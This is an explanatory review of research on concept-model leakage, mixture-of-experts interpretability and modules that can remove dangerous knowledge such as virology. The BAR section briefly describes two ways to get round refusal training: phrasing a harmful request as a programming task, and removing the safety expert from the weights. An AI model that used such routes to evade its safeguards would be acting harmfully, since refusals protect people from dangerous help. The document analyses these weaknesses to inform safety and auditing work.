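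A side channel can increase accuracy substantially. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models on only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. One, trained independently and with almost no leakage, identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. The other had a side channel of 500 unnamed neurons and identified 73.31%.

The drawback is that the concept scores no longer account for the answer. In the worst case, the label predictor ignores them and uses only ψ(x), while the model still displays a plausible list of concepts beside each answer. This can happen even with a simple label predictor. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a linear layer whose only non-zero weight is on a single unnamed neuron. The layer's arithmetic is easy to follow, but it only shows that the answer came from a neuron whose meaning is unknown.

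### How much a model relies on its side channel

Debot and Marra measure this reliance by running the model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. In the second run, only the concepts vary between inputs. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two runs give the same answer, so a model whose answers never depend on its side channel scores 100%.

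The experiments covered five kinds of model and two datasets. In CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive. The concepts were other attributes, such as blond hair, and were not enough to determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts (which digit is in which picture) fully determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition when they could have computed the sum from the concepts, so models can use a side channel even when the task doesn't require it.

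Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs. One model with a linear label predictor reached 84.75% accuracy on CelebA with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of its largest weights for "young" were on unnamed neurons without the penalty and on concepts such as grey hair with it. The penalised models also responded more strongly to interventions.

That easy improvement doesn't hold for every task. On MNIST-Addition, models with simple label predictors were either accurate but dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A linear layer can't add digits using yes-or-no concepts that indicate which digit is present, at least not in the form these models needed, so the side channel was doing part of the calculation as well as supplying information. Debot and Marra got one rule-based model close to perfect on both accuracy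 and independence by giving it better rules. A designer may therefore have to choose between a label predictor that is easy to read and one that can do without the side channel.

The score is an estimate from a sample of inputs. For a measured score of 60% on 1,000 test cases, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but their own formula gives roughly 56% to 64%. More importantly, the score can be misleading when the concepts and side channel carry redundant information, because it is measured by an ablation that replaces the side channel with its average. If the concepts and the side channel can each give the right answer alone, the model scores 100%, but the side channel might still override a person's correction to a concept. An inspector could check for this by changing the concepts while leaving the side channel on.

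### Is some leakage acceptable?

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect to remove. Parisini and colleagues use the biopsy model to argue that leakage is unsafe. If the tumour grade score also carries hidden information about spread, a clinician can't supervise the decision, because the deciding fact isn't shown. Correcting the grade isn't safe either, since it also changes the hidden information.

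Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, and that a model without leakage will then be too inaccurate for anyone to use. He would rather control leakage than remove it, and calls it benign if it meets two conditions. The leaked part R must contain what the concepts leave out about the answer:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Each concept's information must stay in the part that an intervention changes, so that correcting the concept has the effect a person expects and does not change R.

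To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. With the concepts fixed, the model can improve only by putting the missing information into R, which provably gives the first condition under fairly standard assumptions. He has no proof for the second condition, but conjectures that training favours it because moving a concept's information elsewhere would be a more complicated solution.

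His results address the complaint about interventions fairly well. The bird model with 500 unnamed neurons barely responded when he corrected its concepts. Adding the penalty made it respond, and it remained far more accurate than the model without leakage. Its concept scores were also about as good, at 93.65 against 93.90 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the biopsy case, a model like this could keep signs of spread separate from the tumour grade, so correcting the grade would no longer disturb them.

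He is less convincing on whether people can understand the model's decisions. His main evidence is that the five largest weights for each species mostly matched those of a leak-free model. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 between two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point. But 500 small weights can easily add up to more than five large ones. After several corrections, his model also did better than the leak-free one did with all 22 concepts corrected, so some of its answers must have depended on information outside the concepts.

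Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, with or without leakage. This seems to confuse explaining why the model made a prediction with explaining why a bird belongs to its species. A leak-free model with too few concepts is often wrong, but a person can still trace each wrong answer to the concept scores that produced it. He considers most interpretability objections to leakage unfalsifiable because nobody has said which measure of interpretability leakage makes worse. Debot and Marra had already proposed such a measure, and it would be informative to know how his model scores on it.

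Which side is right depends on what the inspection is for. If a doctor wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, one with a well-trained side channel is probably better than a leak-free one that misses a quarter more of the cases. But an auditor can't show that a model never uses some piece of information by reading its concept scores while a side channel is open, however well the model takes corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn spurious shortcuts, with consequences for fairness and privacy, but he regards this as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to address it.

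### Concept layers in language models

These experiments all used images or small synthetic datasets, and Debot and Marra leave language for future work. A list of concepts for a language model would almost certainly be incomplete, because the model must handle nearly any subject. Espinosa Zarlenga expects the case for benign leakage to be strongest for concept models built on large pretrained models, whose internal representations contain far more information than any list of concepts drawn from them.

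He compares his second condition to the aim of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a language model's activations into features that ideally each stand for one concept. Researchers can turn such a feature up or down to steer the output, while the rest of the residual stream still carries unnamed information. This works for steering, but inspecting only the named features misses that information, just as inspecting a bottleneck misses what passes through a side channel.

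A designer could also build a layer of named concepts into a language model and add a residual part for everything else. The share of the output that comes from the concepts can then be a misleading measure of their influence. Suppose the concepts contribute 8.0 to the score of one possible next word and 7.5 to another, and the residual part contributes 0 to the first and 1.0 to the second. The concepts supply 15.5 of the 16.5 points, about 94%, but the second word scores higher, 8.5 to 8.0, only because of the residual part. Debot and Marra's comparison would reveal this, because it tests whether the answer changes when the residual part is switched off.

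## Mixture-of-experts models examined expert by expert

Many of the largest language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. Engineers adopted this design because it gives roughly the quality of a large model with the compute of a smaller one, not to make models easier to inspect. But each expert has its own weights, and it is possible to record which experts run on each token, so several research groups have tried to label experts, remove them, or train them separately.

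### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Each small MLP block is called an expert, and a router chooses which experts process a token. The router is usually a single matrix that turns the token's vector x into one score per expert. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights, multiplies each output by its weight, and adds the results to the residual stream. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router. If K is the set of chosen experts, pᵢ and Eᵢ(x) are the weight and output of expert i, and Sⱼ(x) is the output of shared expert j, then

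layer output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x) over the experts i in K + Σ Sⱼ(x) over all shared experts j

Suppose a layer has four experts and no shared ones, the router selects the top two (k = 2), and the weights for some token are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The output is 0.5E₁(x) + 0.3E₂(x). Experts 3 and 4 contribute nothing to this token at this layer, which is a cleaner separation than attention heads offer. Deleting expert 1 makes the router select experts 2 and 3, so the result reflects both the loss of expert 1 and the addition of expert 3. Setting expert 1's output to zero while leaving it selected would show the loss without the addition, so the two tests can give different results.

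A router left to itself may send nearly everything to a few experts and ignore the rest, so developers add a load-balancing penalty during training. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the usual form, in which n is the number of experts the router can choose from, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average weight:

penalty = n(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

With four experts and one chosen per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with full weight gives 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

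This penalty works against clean specialisation because developers often compute it over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about chemistry, a chemistry expert would receive most of the tokens, and the penalty pushes the router to spread them over unrelated experts. Wang and colleagues found that computing the penalty over a much larger and more varied set of documents mostly removes the conflict, since the router can then use all the experts evenly while still treating each subject differently.

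### Probing and labelling experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) asked whether experts are easier to understand than the MLP blocks of ordinary "dense" models, which run in full on every token. Neurons in dense models are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one.

The researchers compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including verbs, loops in computer code, and fractions in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. For each concept, they trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers limited here to between 1 and 64 neurons. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Probes that used a single neuron from an expert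 often had nearly perfect scores. Single-neuron probes did much worse in dense models, but the gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion.

The method favours the experts somewhat. The researchers kept the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave OLMoE 1,024 chances per concept and the dense model 32. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of an expert's test tokens are verbs, a probe that always answers "verb" gets an F1 of 0.95 without detecting anything, so the scores could be too high unless the researchers rebalanced the examples after selecting the tokens. The trend across models is harder to attribute to these biases. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token, had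 noticeably cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts, about 1,100 of them across 14 layers of three models. They searched 2 million tokens of text for the snippets in which each expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 20 of these snippets and the words the expert promoted most, then wrote a one-sentence label. To test the label, the same model used it to distinguish ten more of the expert's top snippets from ten from other experts in the layer. Most labels scored above 0.8.

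The labels mostly describe narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. Another, in ERNIE, continues phrases after words like "and", as in "boots and the like". An expert in Qwen3 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. A few experts cover something close to a subject, such as an OLMoE expert for patents and legal documents.

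To check this without written labels, the researchers sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words and measured how much each expert's preferred words differed from the layer's average. In late layers, experts differed from the average far more with 5,000 narrow clusters than with 10 broad ones. This fits the idea that each expert does a small job, but merging narrow clusters into broad ones tends to hide differences, so the measure would probably show some gap whatever the experts did.

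### How far to trust the labels

To test whether the labels describe what experts do to the output, Herbst and colleagues took 30 experts from OLMoE and wrote 20 sentences for each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, "the" should activate one expert, which should then promote "room". They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their contribution to the target word's logit. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time.

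These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Only eight experts run on each token, and the others contribute zero, so any active expert that helps the target word at all will rank in the top eight. An expert picked at random would be inactive about 87.5% of the time, so an inactivity rate of 80% doesn't indicate selectivity. The better evidence is that the same experts were consistently active on the sentences written for them.

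The test also measures only an expert's direct effect, so it doesn't show whether OLMoE would still close brackets without the bracket expert.

The labels are also based on extreme cases. OLMoE sends each token to an eighth of its experts, so the average expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens in its layer, but only 40 snippets determine both its label and its score. Within those snippets, a common pattern can obscure the others. One OLMoE expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets. It also completed file paths and words like "jungle" and "Answers", and the label matched only 30% of its held-out snippets.

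An auditor looking for experts that handle dangerous biology could therefore miss one for which this is only a secondary function. Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative and checking them with ablations and unusual inputs, and they warn against relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

### Why more experts might mean cleaner neurons

Networks often need to represent more features of their input than they have dimensions. They can do this by storing features in overlapping directions, which works well as long as few features occur at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons.

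In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied superposition in toy networks that compress 100 artificial features and then try to reconstruct them. One dense network had 20 dimensions, and three other networks divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension, so they had less superposition, probably because features in different experts can't interfere with each other. All three networks with experts kept between 20% and 25% of them active, so the comparison tests the effect of the number of experts rather than how sparsely the router uses them.

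Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that this could make models easier to interpret without making them worse. In their experiments, however, the dense network reconstructed its input more accurately in every condition, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Specialisation was also far from complete. In a larger set of toy models with an ordinary starting point for training, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. Setting up the router so that each expert started with its own features reduced this to 335.

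The researchers say they are uncertain how relevant their results are to real models. The features they used were artificial and mostly independent of each other, the networks had no attention, and in many experiments only one expert was active at a time. They also use "monosemantic" to mean that features don't overlap, which is a weaker condition than having a neuron for each feature. The toy results make Herbst and colleagues' findings more plausible, but don't confirm the explanation in a full-sized model.

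### Monet and its 262,144 experts

If ordinary experts do small jobs, deleting one won't remove a subject. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) looked for subject specialists in OLMoE across 14 academic fields and found none by their criterion. Their own design uses a huge number of tiny experts, so that a person can remove a subject by deleting the few thousand experts that deal with it.

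Each layer of Monet has 262,144 experts. Storing them all separately would take far too much memory, so the model builds each one from two halves, using 512 first halves and 512 second halves (512 × 512 = 262,144). In the simpler of two versions, expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the first half, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to the second, and σ is the neurons' nonlinear rule. These experts are therefore not separate in structure. Each one shares a half with 1,022 others, and removing it means blocking one pairing while both halves stay in the model.

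Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router was at least twice as likely to use it for that subject as for any other. They then removed each subject's experts, about 2% of the total on average, and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Accuracy in the targeted subject fell by 5.5 percentage points for chemistry and 4.7 for biology, but by only 1.2 for physics and 0.8 for law. Accuracy in other subjects mostly changed by less than two points. The drops are hard to interpret because a Monet of this size gets only about 35% of MMLU questions right and guessing would get 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

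The results for programming languages are clearer. When the researchers removed the Python experts from a version trained on code, the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the scores for other languages fell by 1.1 points on average. Removing the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points, so the method doesn't work equally well for every language.

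Park and colleagues also tried to make the model less toxic by removing experts that were most active when it produced toxic text. Removing 4.1% of the experts cut the probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 93% to 77% without changing average benchmark performance. Removing 14.4% cut it to 56% and slightly lowered performance. That is a useful reduction, but the model still gave toxic output on these prompts more than half the time, so it clearly has other ways to produce it, even though Park and colleagues describe the method as cutting out the harmful knowledge itself.

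Monet's general performance is slightly below that of similar dense models. The better of its 4.1-billion-parameter versions averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters. Park and colleagues trained no larger versions, and they describe their methods for choosing which experts to remove as basic.

### Training groups of experts to share a subject

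Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), kept ordinary-sized experts in EMO and changed the training so that groups of experts would specialise together. This training needs no subject labels because it relies on each document usually sticking to one subject. The router averages the weights it gives each expert over all the tokens in a document and selects the d experts with the highest averages. Every token in that document must then choose its experts from this pool. The pool size d varies randomly from document to document so that the finished model can work with subsets of different sizes.

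EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and uses 8 per token. Compared with a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data, the complete EMO scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) and slightly lower on the other four groups of tests, including school mathematics (12.0 against 13.9).

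The researchers then cut the model down for one subject at a time. They ran a few sample questions, ranked the experts in each layer by average router weight, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25% of its experts left, and about 3 with 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, which on MMLU would leave it little better than guessing. It still did badly when the experts were chosen by a more sophisticated method, so the difference does seem to come from training.

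The groups also correspond to recognisable subjects. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's clusters matched subjects such as health and US politics, while the standard model's clusters matched categories such as prepositions and proper names. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model, so even in EMO much of the early processing is probably common to all subjects.

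These experiments mainly show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not whether the rest of the model would lose the subject if that group were deleted. That matters when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability. For future work, Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts linked to gambling or adult content in products for children, restricting access to biomedical experts, and monitoring for mismatches, such as a maths question that strongly activates experts for creative writing.

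In one small experiment, the researchers took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further on its own, and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the group had done by itself.

### FlexOlmo and experts that owners can withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one expert per data owner in each layer. The design suits an owner, such as a newspaper, that wants a model to learn from its archive without handing the archive over and might want to withdraw later.

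The developers begin with a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. Each owner receives a copy and adds a second expert next to the public one in each layer. The owner then trains only the new expert and its row of the router on private data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the experts can later work together without having been trained together. The developers then put all the experts in one model and stack their router rows into a single matrix. In a test with four datasets and a simplified router, leaving out this coordinated training lowered the average score from 44.4 to 38.8.

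The full model had eight experts, one for public text and seven for datasets such as news, code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 across the researchers' tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. Only the news expert and its router row learned from the news data, so deleting them removes everything that did. This is much stronger evidence that the opt-out works than a drop in a benchmark score. There is one small exception, an optional final step that adjusts all the router rows on public texts chosen to resemble each owner's data. The rows that remain after a deletion could keep a faint trace of that choice.

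The guarantee covers an expert's data but not the model's abilities. The public model scored 76.0 at writing news without the news dataset, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Removing a virology expert would likewise guarantee that its papers were gone, but the model might still have learned a good deal of virology from public text.

Testing FlexOlmo's experts separately can also give the wrong impression of the joined model. On MMLU, the best single expert scored 56.5 and the joined model scored 60.4. On a set of college admission tests and similar exams, the scores were 42.0 and 45.1. An evaluator who tested each expert for a dangerous skill could therefore underestimate what they can do together. For data leaks, the error went the other way. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the maths dataset, a model trained on that dataset alone reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word,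 while the joined model reproduced 0.7%. (The public model managed 0.1% without having seen them.)

### BAR and the return of shared changes

FlexOlmo's experts learned from large amounts of text, as in the first stage of training a language model. Post-training, which comes later, teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training with a method called BAR and found that keeping all the shared parts frozen no longer works.

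Ai2's *Train separately, merge together*, an April 2026 blog post about the same project, reports that post-training failed badly when the shared parts were frozen. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the reward did not rise at all. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its main test with the shared parts frozen, and 46.4 when training could also change the input embeddings (the starting vectors for tokens) and the output layer. Ai2's explanation is that post-training changes how a model behaves, which depends on more than the knowledge stored in MLP blocks.

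BAR therefore unfreezes the shared parts in stages. They stay frozen during mid-training, which is extra training on large amounts of specialist text. The embeddings and output layer can change during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. All the shared parts can change during reinforcement learning. Each expert then has its own version of the shared parts, and the researchers average these versions when they combine the experts. Finally, they train the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

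BAR keeps its experts less separate than FlexOlmo does. Reinforcement learning for the maths and code experts changes attention layers that the safety expert will also depend on. If the maths expert is later deleted, its influence on the averaged attention layers remains. BAR still makes it easy to improve one expert at a time. Ai2 reports that a better code expert raised the joined model's code score by 16.5 points and left the other categories essentially unchanged.

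### Does safety behaviour survive joining?

Morrison and colleagues trained BAR's safety expert to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and measured safety as an average over five benchmarks. They also tried the simpler method of training separate dense models and averaging all their weights.

| Model | Safety score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3 | 31.3 |
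| Starting model with the safety expert | 94.6 | 35.6 |
| BAR with maths, code and tool-use experts | 74.9 | 46.5 |
| BAR with the safety expert as well | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Separate models averaged, without mid-training | 78.5 | 36.9 |
| Separate models averaged, with mid-training | 9.1 | 6.5 |

The safety expert kept almost all of its benefit when BAR joined it to the other experts, but averaging whole models did not preserve that benefit. The averaged model that scored 9.1 was broken in nearly every respect, so its safety score means little. The one that scored 78.5 is more informative because it worked reasonably well. Its safety score was close to those of the maths, code and tool-use experts, which had no specialised safety data, so most of what the safety training added seems to have been lost in the averaging.

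A safety result from a separate model can therefore survive joining, depending on how the developers join the models. BAR's developers trained the router after joining, on data that included safety examples, so they partly rebuilt the safety behaviour for the new model. It would be interesting to know how the score changes if the router never sees such examples. The average could also hide weaknesses. For instance, the router might send a harmful request written as a programming task mostly to the code expert, and the model might answer it even though it refuses the same request in plain English.

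A removable safety expert is also a risk. Without it, BAR scored about 19 points lower on safety but almost as well on maths and code. Anyone with access to the weights could run the model without that expert. If refusals depend mostly on one module, someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can remove that module as easily as a newspaper can withdraw its archive.

### Parameters outside the experts

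Understanding every expert perfectly would still leave part of the model unexplained. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters with all eight experts and uses 20 billion when four are active, so the four inactive experts hold 17 billion, or about 4.25 billion each. All eight experts together hold about 34 billion, which leaves roughly 3 billion parameters that belong to no expert. These include the attention layers, the embeddings, the output layer and the router, and every token passes through them.

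Attention layers can also do important work. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete names consists entirely of attention heads, so if a mixture-of-experts model did the task the same way, someone who inspected only its experts would miss the main mechanism. Information can also bypass the routed experts through the residual stream and, in models like EMO, through the shared expert.

An expert's label describes its work only on the tokens the router currently sends it. If later training changes the router, the expert may receive different tokens and do something its label doesn't mention, even if its own weights stay the same. An auditor would have to check the labels again after any change to the router. GRAM, a language model whose developers assign modules by data label, avoids this problem because it has no learned router.

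### The number of possible combinations

OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token in each layer. The number of possible sets is

64! / (8! × 56!) = 4,426,165,368

and a choice of one set in each of its 16 layers gives about 2 × 10¹⁵⁴ possibilities. Inspecting the 64 experts in a layer one at a time tests none of these sets as a set.

Within a single layer, the experts' weighted outputs add up, so someone who knows each expert's output and weight for a given token can calculate the layer's output for any set of experts. Later layers, however, respond to that total in a nonlinear way. Two experts that each have little effect alone could therefore together cause a response that neither would cause by itself, and inspecting experts one at a time cannot rule this out.

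The features that seem to make experts easier to label also increase the number of possible sets of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose experts got the best labels in Herbst and colleagues' study, runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, which allows about 1.43 trillion possible sets per layer.

An auditor could record which sets of experts the router chooses during testing and flag any new sets it chooses when people use the model. A trained router probably uses only a small fraction of the possible sets, which would make this more practical. But the 2 million tokens Herbst and colleagues used for labelling could have covered at most 0.05% of the possible sets in one OLMoE layer, so a monitor with a similar amount of test data might flag a lot of ordinary text.

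## GRAM, a language model with removable knowledge modules

In GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), developers pick a few subjects before training and give each one its own module. They steer much of what the model learns about a subject into its module so that they can later remove the module. In most mixture-of-experts models, a learned router determines which expert does what, and people have to work out the experts' jobs afterwards.

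Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed GRAM at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They designed it for dual-use knowledge, which might help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could run the model with its virology module, and everyone else could use the same model without it. A developer could also use data filtering, the usual standard for removing an ability, to train a separate model for each group of users without the data that the group shouldn't benefit from, but this requires a full training run for each model.

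### From separate experts to routed learning

GRAM's most direct early ancestor is DEMix, which Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues described in *DEMix Layers* (2021). They replaced every MLP block in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. They used each document's source label to send all its tokens to the same expert. After training, they could add an expert for a new source, or remove an existing expert to approximate a model that had never been trained on text from that expert's source.

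Only the experts were separate, though. The attention layers and embeddings learned from all eight sources, so deleting the medical expert would leave whatever those shared parts had learned from medical papers. Each expert also had to learn ordinary English separately, which works badly for a subject with little text.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, found a more flexible way to control where a network learns something. After each prediction, the training algorithm works backwards from the error and computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The gradient at a component v depends on the gradients at every component u that reads from it. Gradient routing multiplies each of these contributions by a weight α that depends on the training example:

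routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v

Setting α = 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. Setting α = 0 on a connection stops gradients from flowing back along it for that example. The forward computation doesn't change, so a component can help predict a sentence about viruses without learning from it.

In one test on a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed what the model learned from predicting the word "California" into a single dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, that dimension also promoted words they had not routed, like "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In another test, they routed 20 words related to virology, including "virus" and "genome", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a larger model. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 1.69 on virology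 text and by 1.94 on educational web pages. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on web pages and two virology documents. The loss on web pages fell to within 0.03 of its original value, but the loss on virology stayed 0.18 higher. This showed that the neurons held something specific to virology, which the deletion alone would not have shown.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, moved the blocking of gradients from a network's activations to its parameters. Blocking at the activations disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets some of the protected weights change. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the protected parameters. On text known to be safe, it also switches off the parameters reserved for the dangerous subject, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

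GRAM removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, it removed more biology than filtering the training data did, even when the filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. GRAM needed about 5% more training compute to reach the same general performance.

### Training on a core batch and a virology batch

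GRAM keeps a large MLP block in each layer, called the core MLP, and adds one small MLP module per subject beside it. Each layer computes

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the vector entering the layer, E₁ is the core MLP, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. With only virology switched on, the output is E₁(h_in) + E_virology(h_in). The operator sets the switches, and they stay the same for every token.

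The main test model has 800 million parameters, not counting the modules. Its core MLP has 6,400 neurons per layer, and each of the four modules has 640. The attention layers, embeddings and everything else outside the modules count as core parameters.

When a batch of virology text arrives, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core parameters only with a set probability, the auxiliary spread. When a batch of general text arrives (a core batch), the core runs and training always updates it. With another probability, the core robustness, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns. This gets the core used to working both with and without modules. For the 800M model, the spread was 0.5 and the robustness 0.2, which gives the following pattern:

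| Batch | What runs | Core learns? | Virology module learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | core and virology module | half the time | always |
| General text, 80% of batches | core only | yes | no |
| General text, 5% of batches | core and virology module | yes | yes |
| General text, 15% of batches | core and another module | yes | no |

The core therefore learns from half of the virology batches, so deleting GRAM's virology module doesn't remove everything that learned from virology. Deleting FlexOlmo's news expert, by comparison, removes practically everything that learned from the news archive. The case for GRAM has to rest on measurements of how much virology knowledge remains after the module is deleted.

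The name "virology module" is also a little misleading, because the module learned from several times more general text than virology. The 800M model trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text, and the module learned from 5% of that, or about 800 million tokens. The virology data had only about 40 million tokens, which the developers sampled three times as often as usual, for a total of roughly 120 million.

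### The compute ratio

To measure what remains after a removal, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. They ask how far through its training the baseline was when it predicted a subject equally well:

compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 2.63 at step 6,000 and 2.50 at the end. If a GRAM model without its virology module also has a loss of 2.63, its compute ratio is 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. The ratio would ideally be at least 1 on every subject the developers keep and 0 on every subject they remove.

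In this example, a ratio of 0.6 means the model's loss is only about 5% above the baseline's, not that 40% of the ability has gone, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. The measure allows fair comparisons between subjects and model sizes, but it can make a small difference in prediction look like a large difference in knowledge.

### Removing story topics

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on about 2 million computer-generated children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Four topics got modules, and the other 44 served as general text. The models had 26 million parameters. The comparison included three other ways to remove a topic:

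- Data filtering trained five models from scratch, one on the general stories alone and four with one extra topic each.
- LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights. The researchers trained a model on general stories only, froze it, and then trained one adapter per topic on top of it.
- MaxEnt is an after-the-fact unlearning method. It takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics.

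The table below lists average compute ratios, including those for DEMix. The last column shows the ratios after the researchers fine-tuned each model on a few stories from the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
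| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results are close to those of data filtering in every column, and it took one training run instead of five. The LoRA adapters gave a wider gap between kept and removed topics but did worse on general stories, so the better method here depends on how much general performance matters. DEMix did badly throughout because its topic experts had to learn the language from a small share of the stories.

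On the same stories, raising the spread from 0 to 1 increased the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. At a spread of 0, the core never learned from the removable topics, so the 0.69 must come almost entirely from general stories. With the robustness at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but only 0.87 with a module switched on. With the robustness at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored 0.79 without them. Values in between avoided both problems.

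GRAM also worked with more topics. When the researchers raised the number of modules from 4 to 20, scores stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and near 0.9 on the topics kept. Scores on the removed topics rose modestly with the number of modules, ranging from 0.65 to 0.74.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The researchers trained the 800M models on web pages, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They put general scientific papers in the core data and processed them in the same way as the papers on special subjects. Otherwise, a model without the virology module might have done badly on virology papers just because it had not been trained on their format.

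GRAM and the LoRA adapters both scored close to data filtering on general text, on the subjects kept, and on the subjects removed. With its module switched on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology. The researchers could also multiply the module's output by any number between 0 and 1. Increasing that number raised the virology score smoothly and left general performance unchanged.

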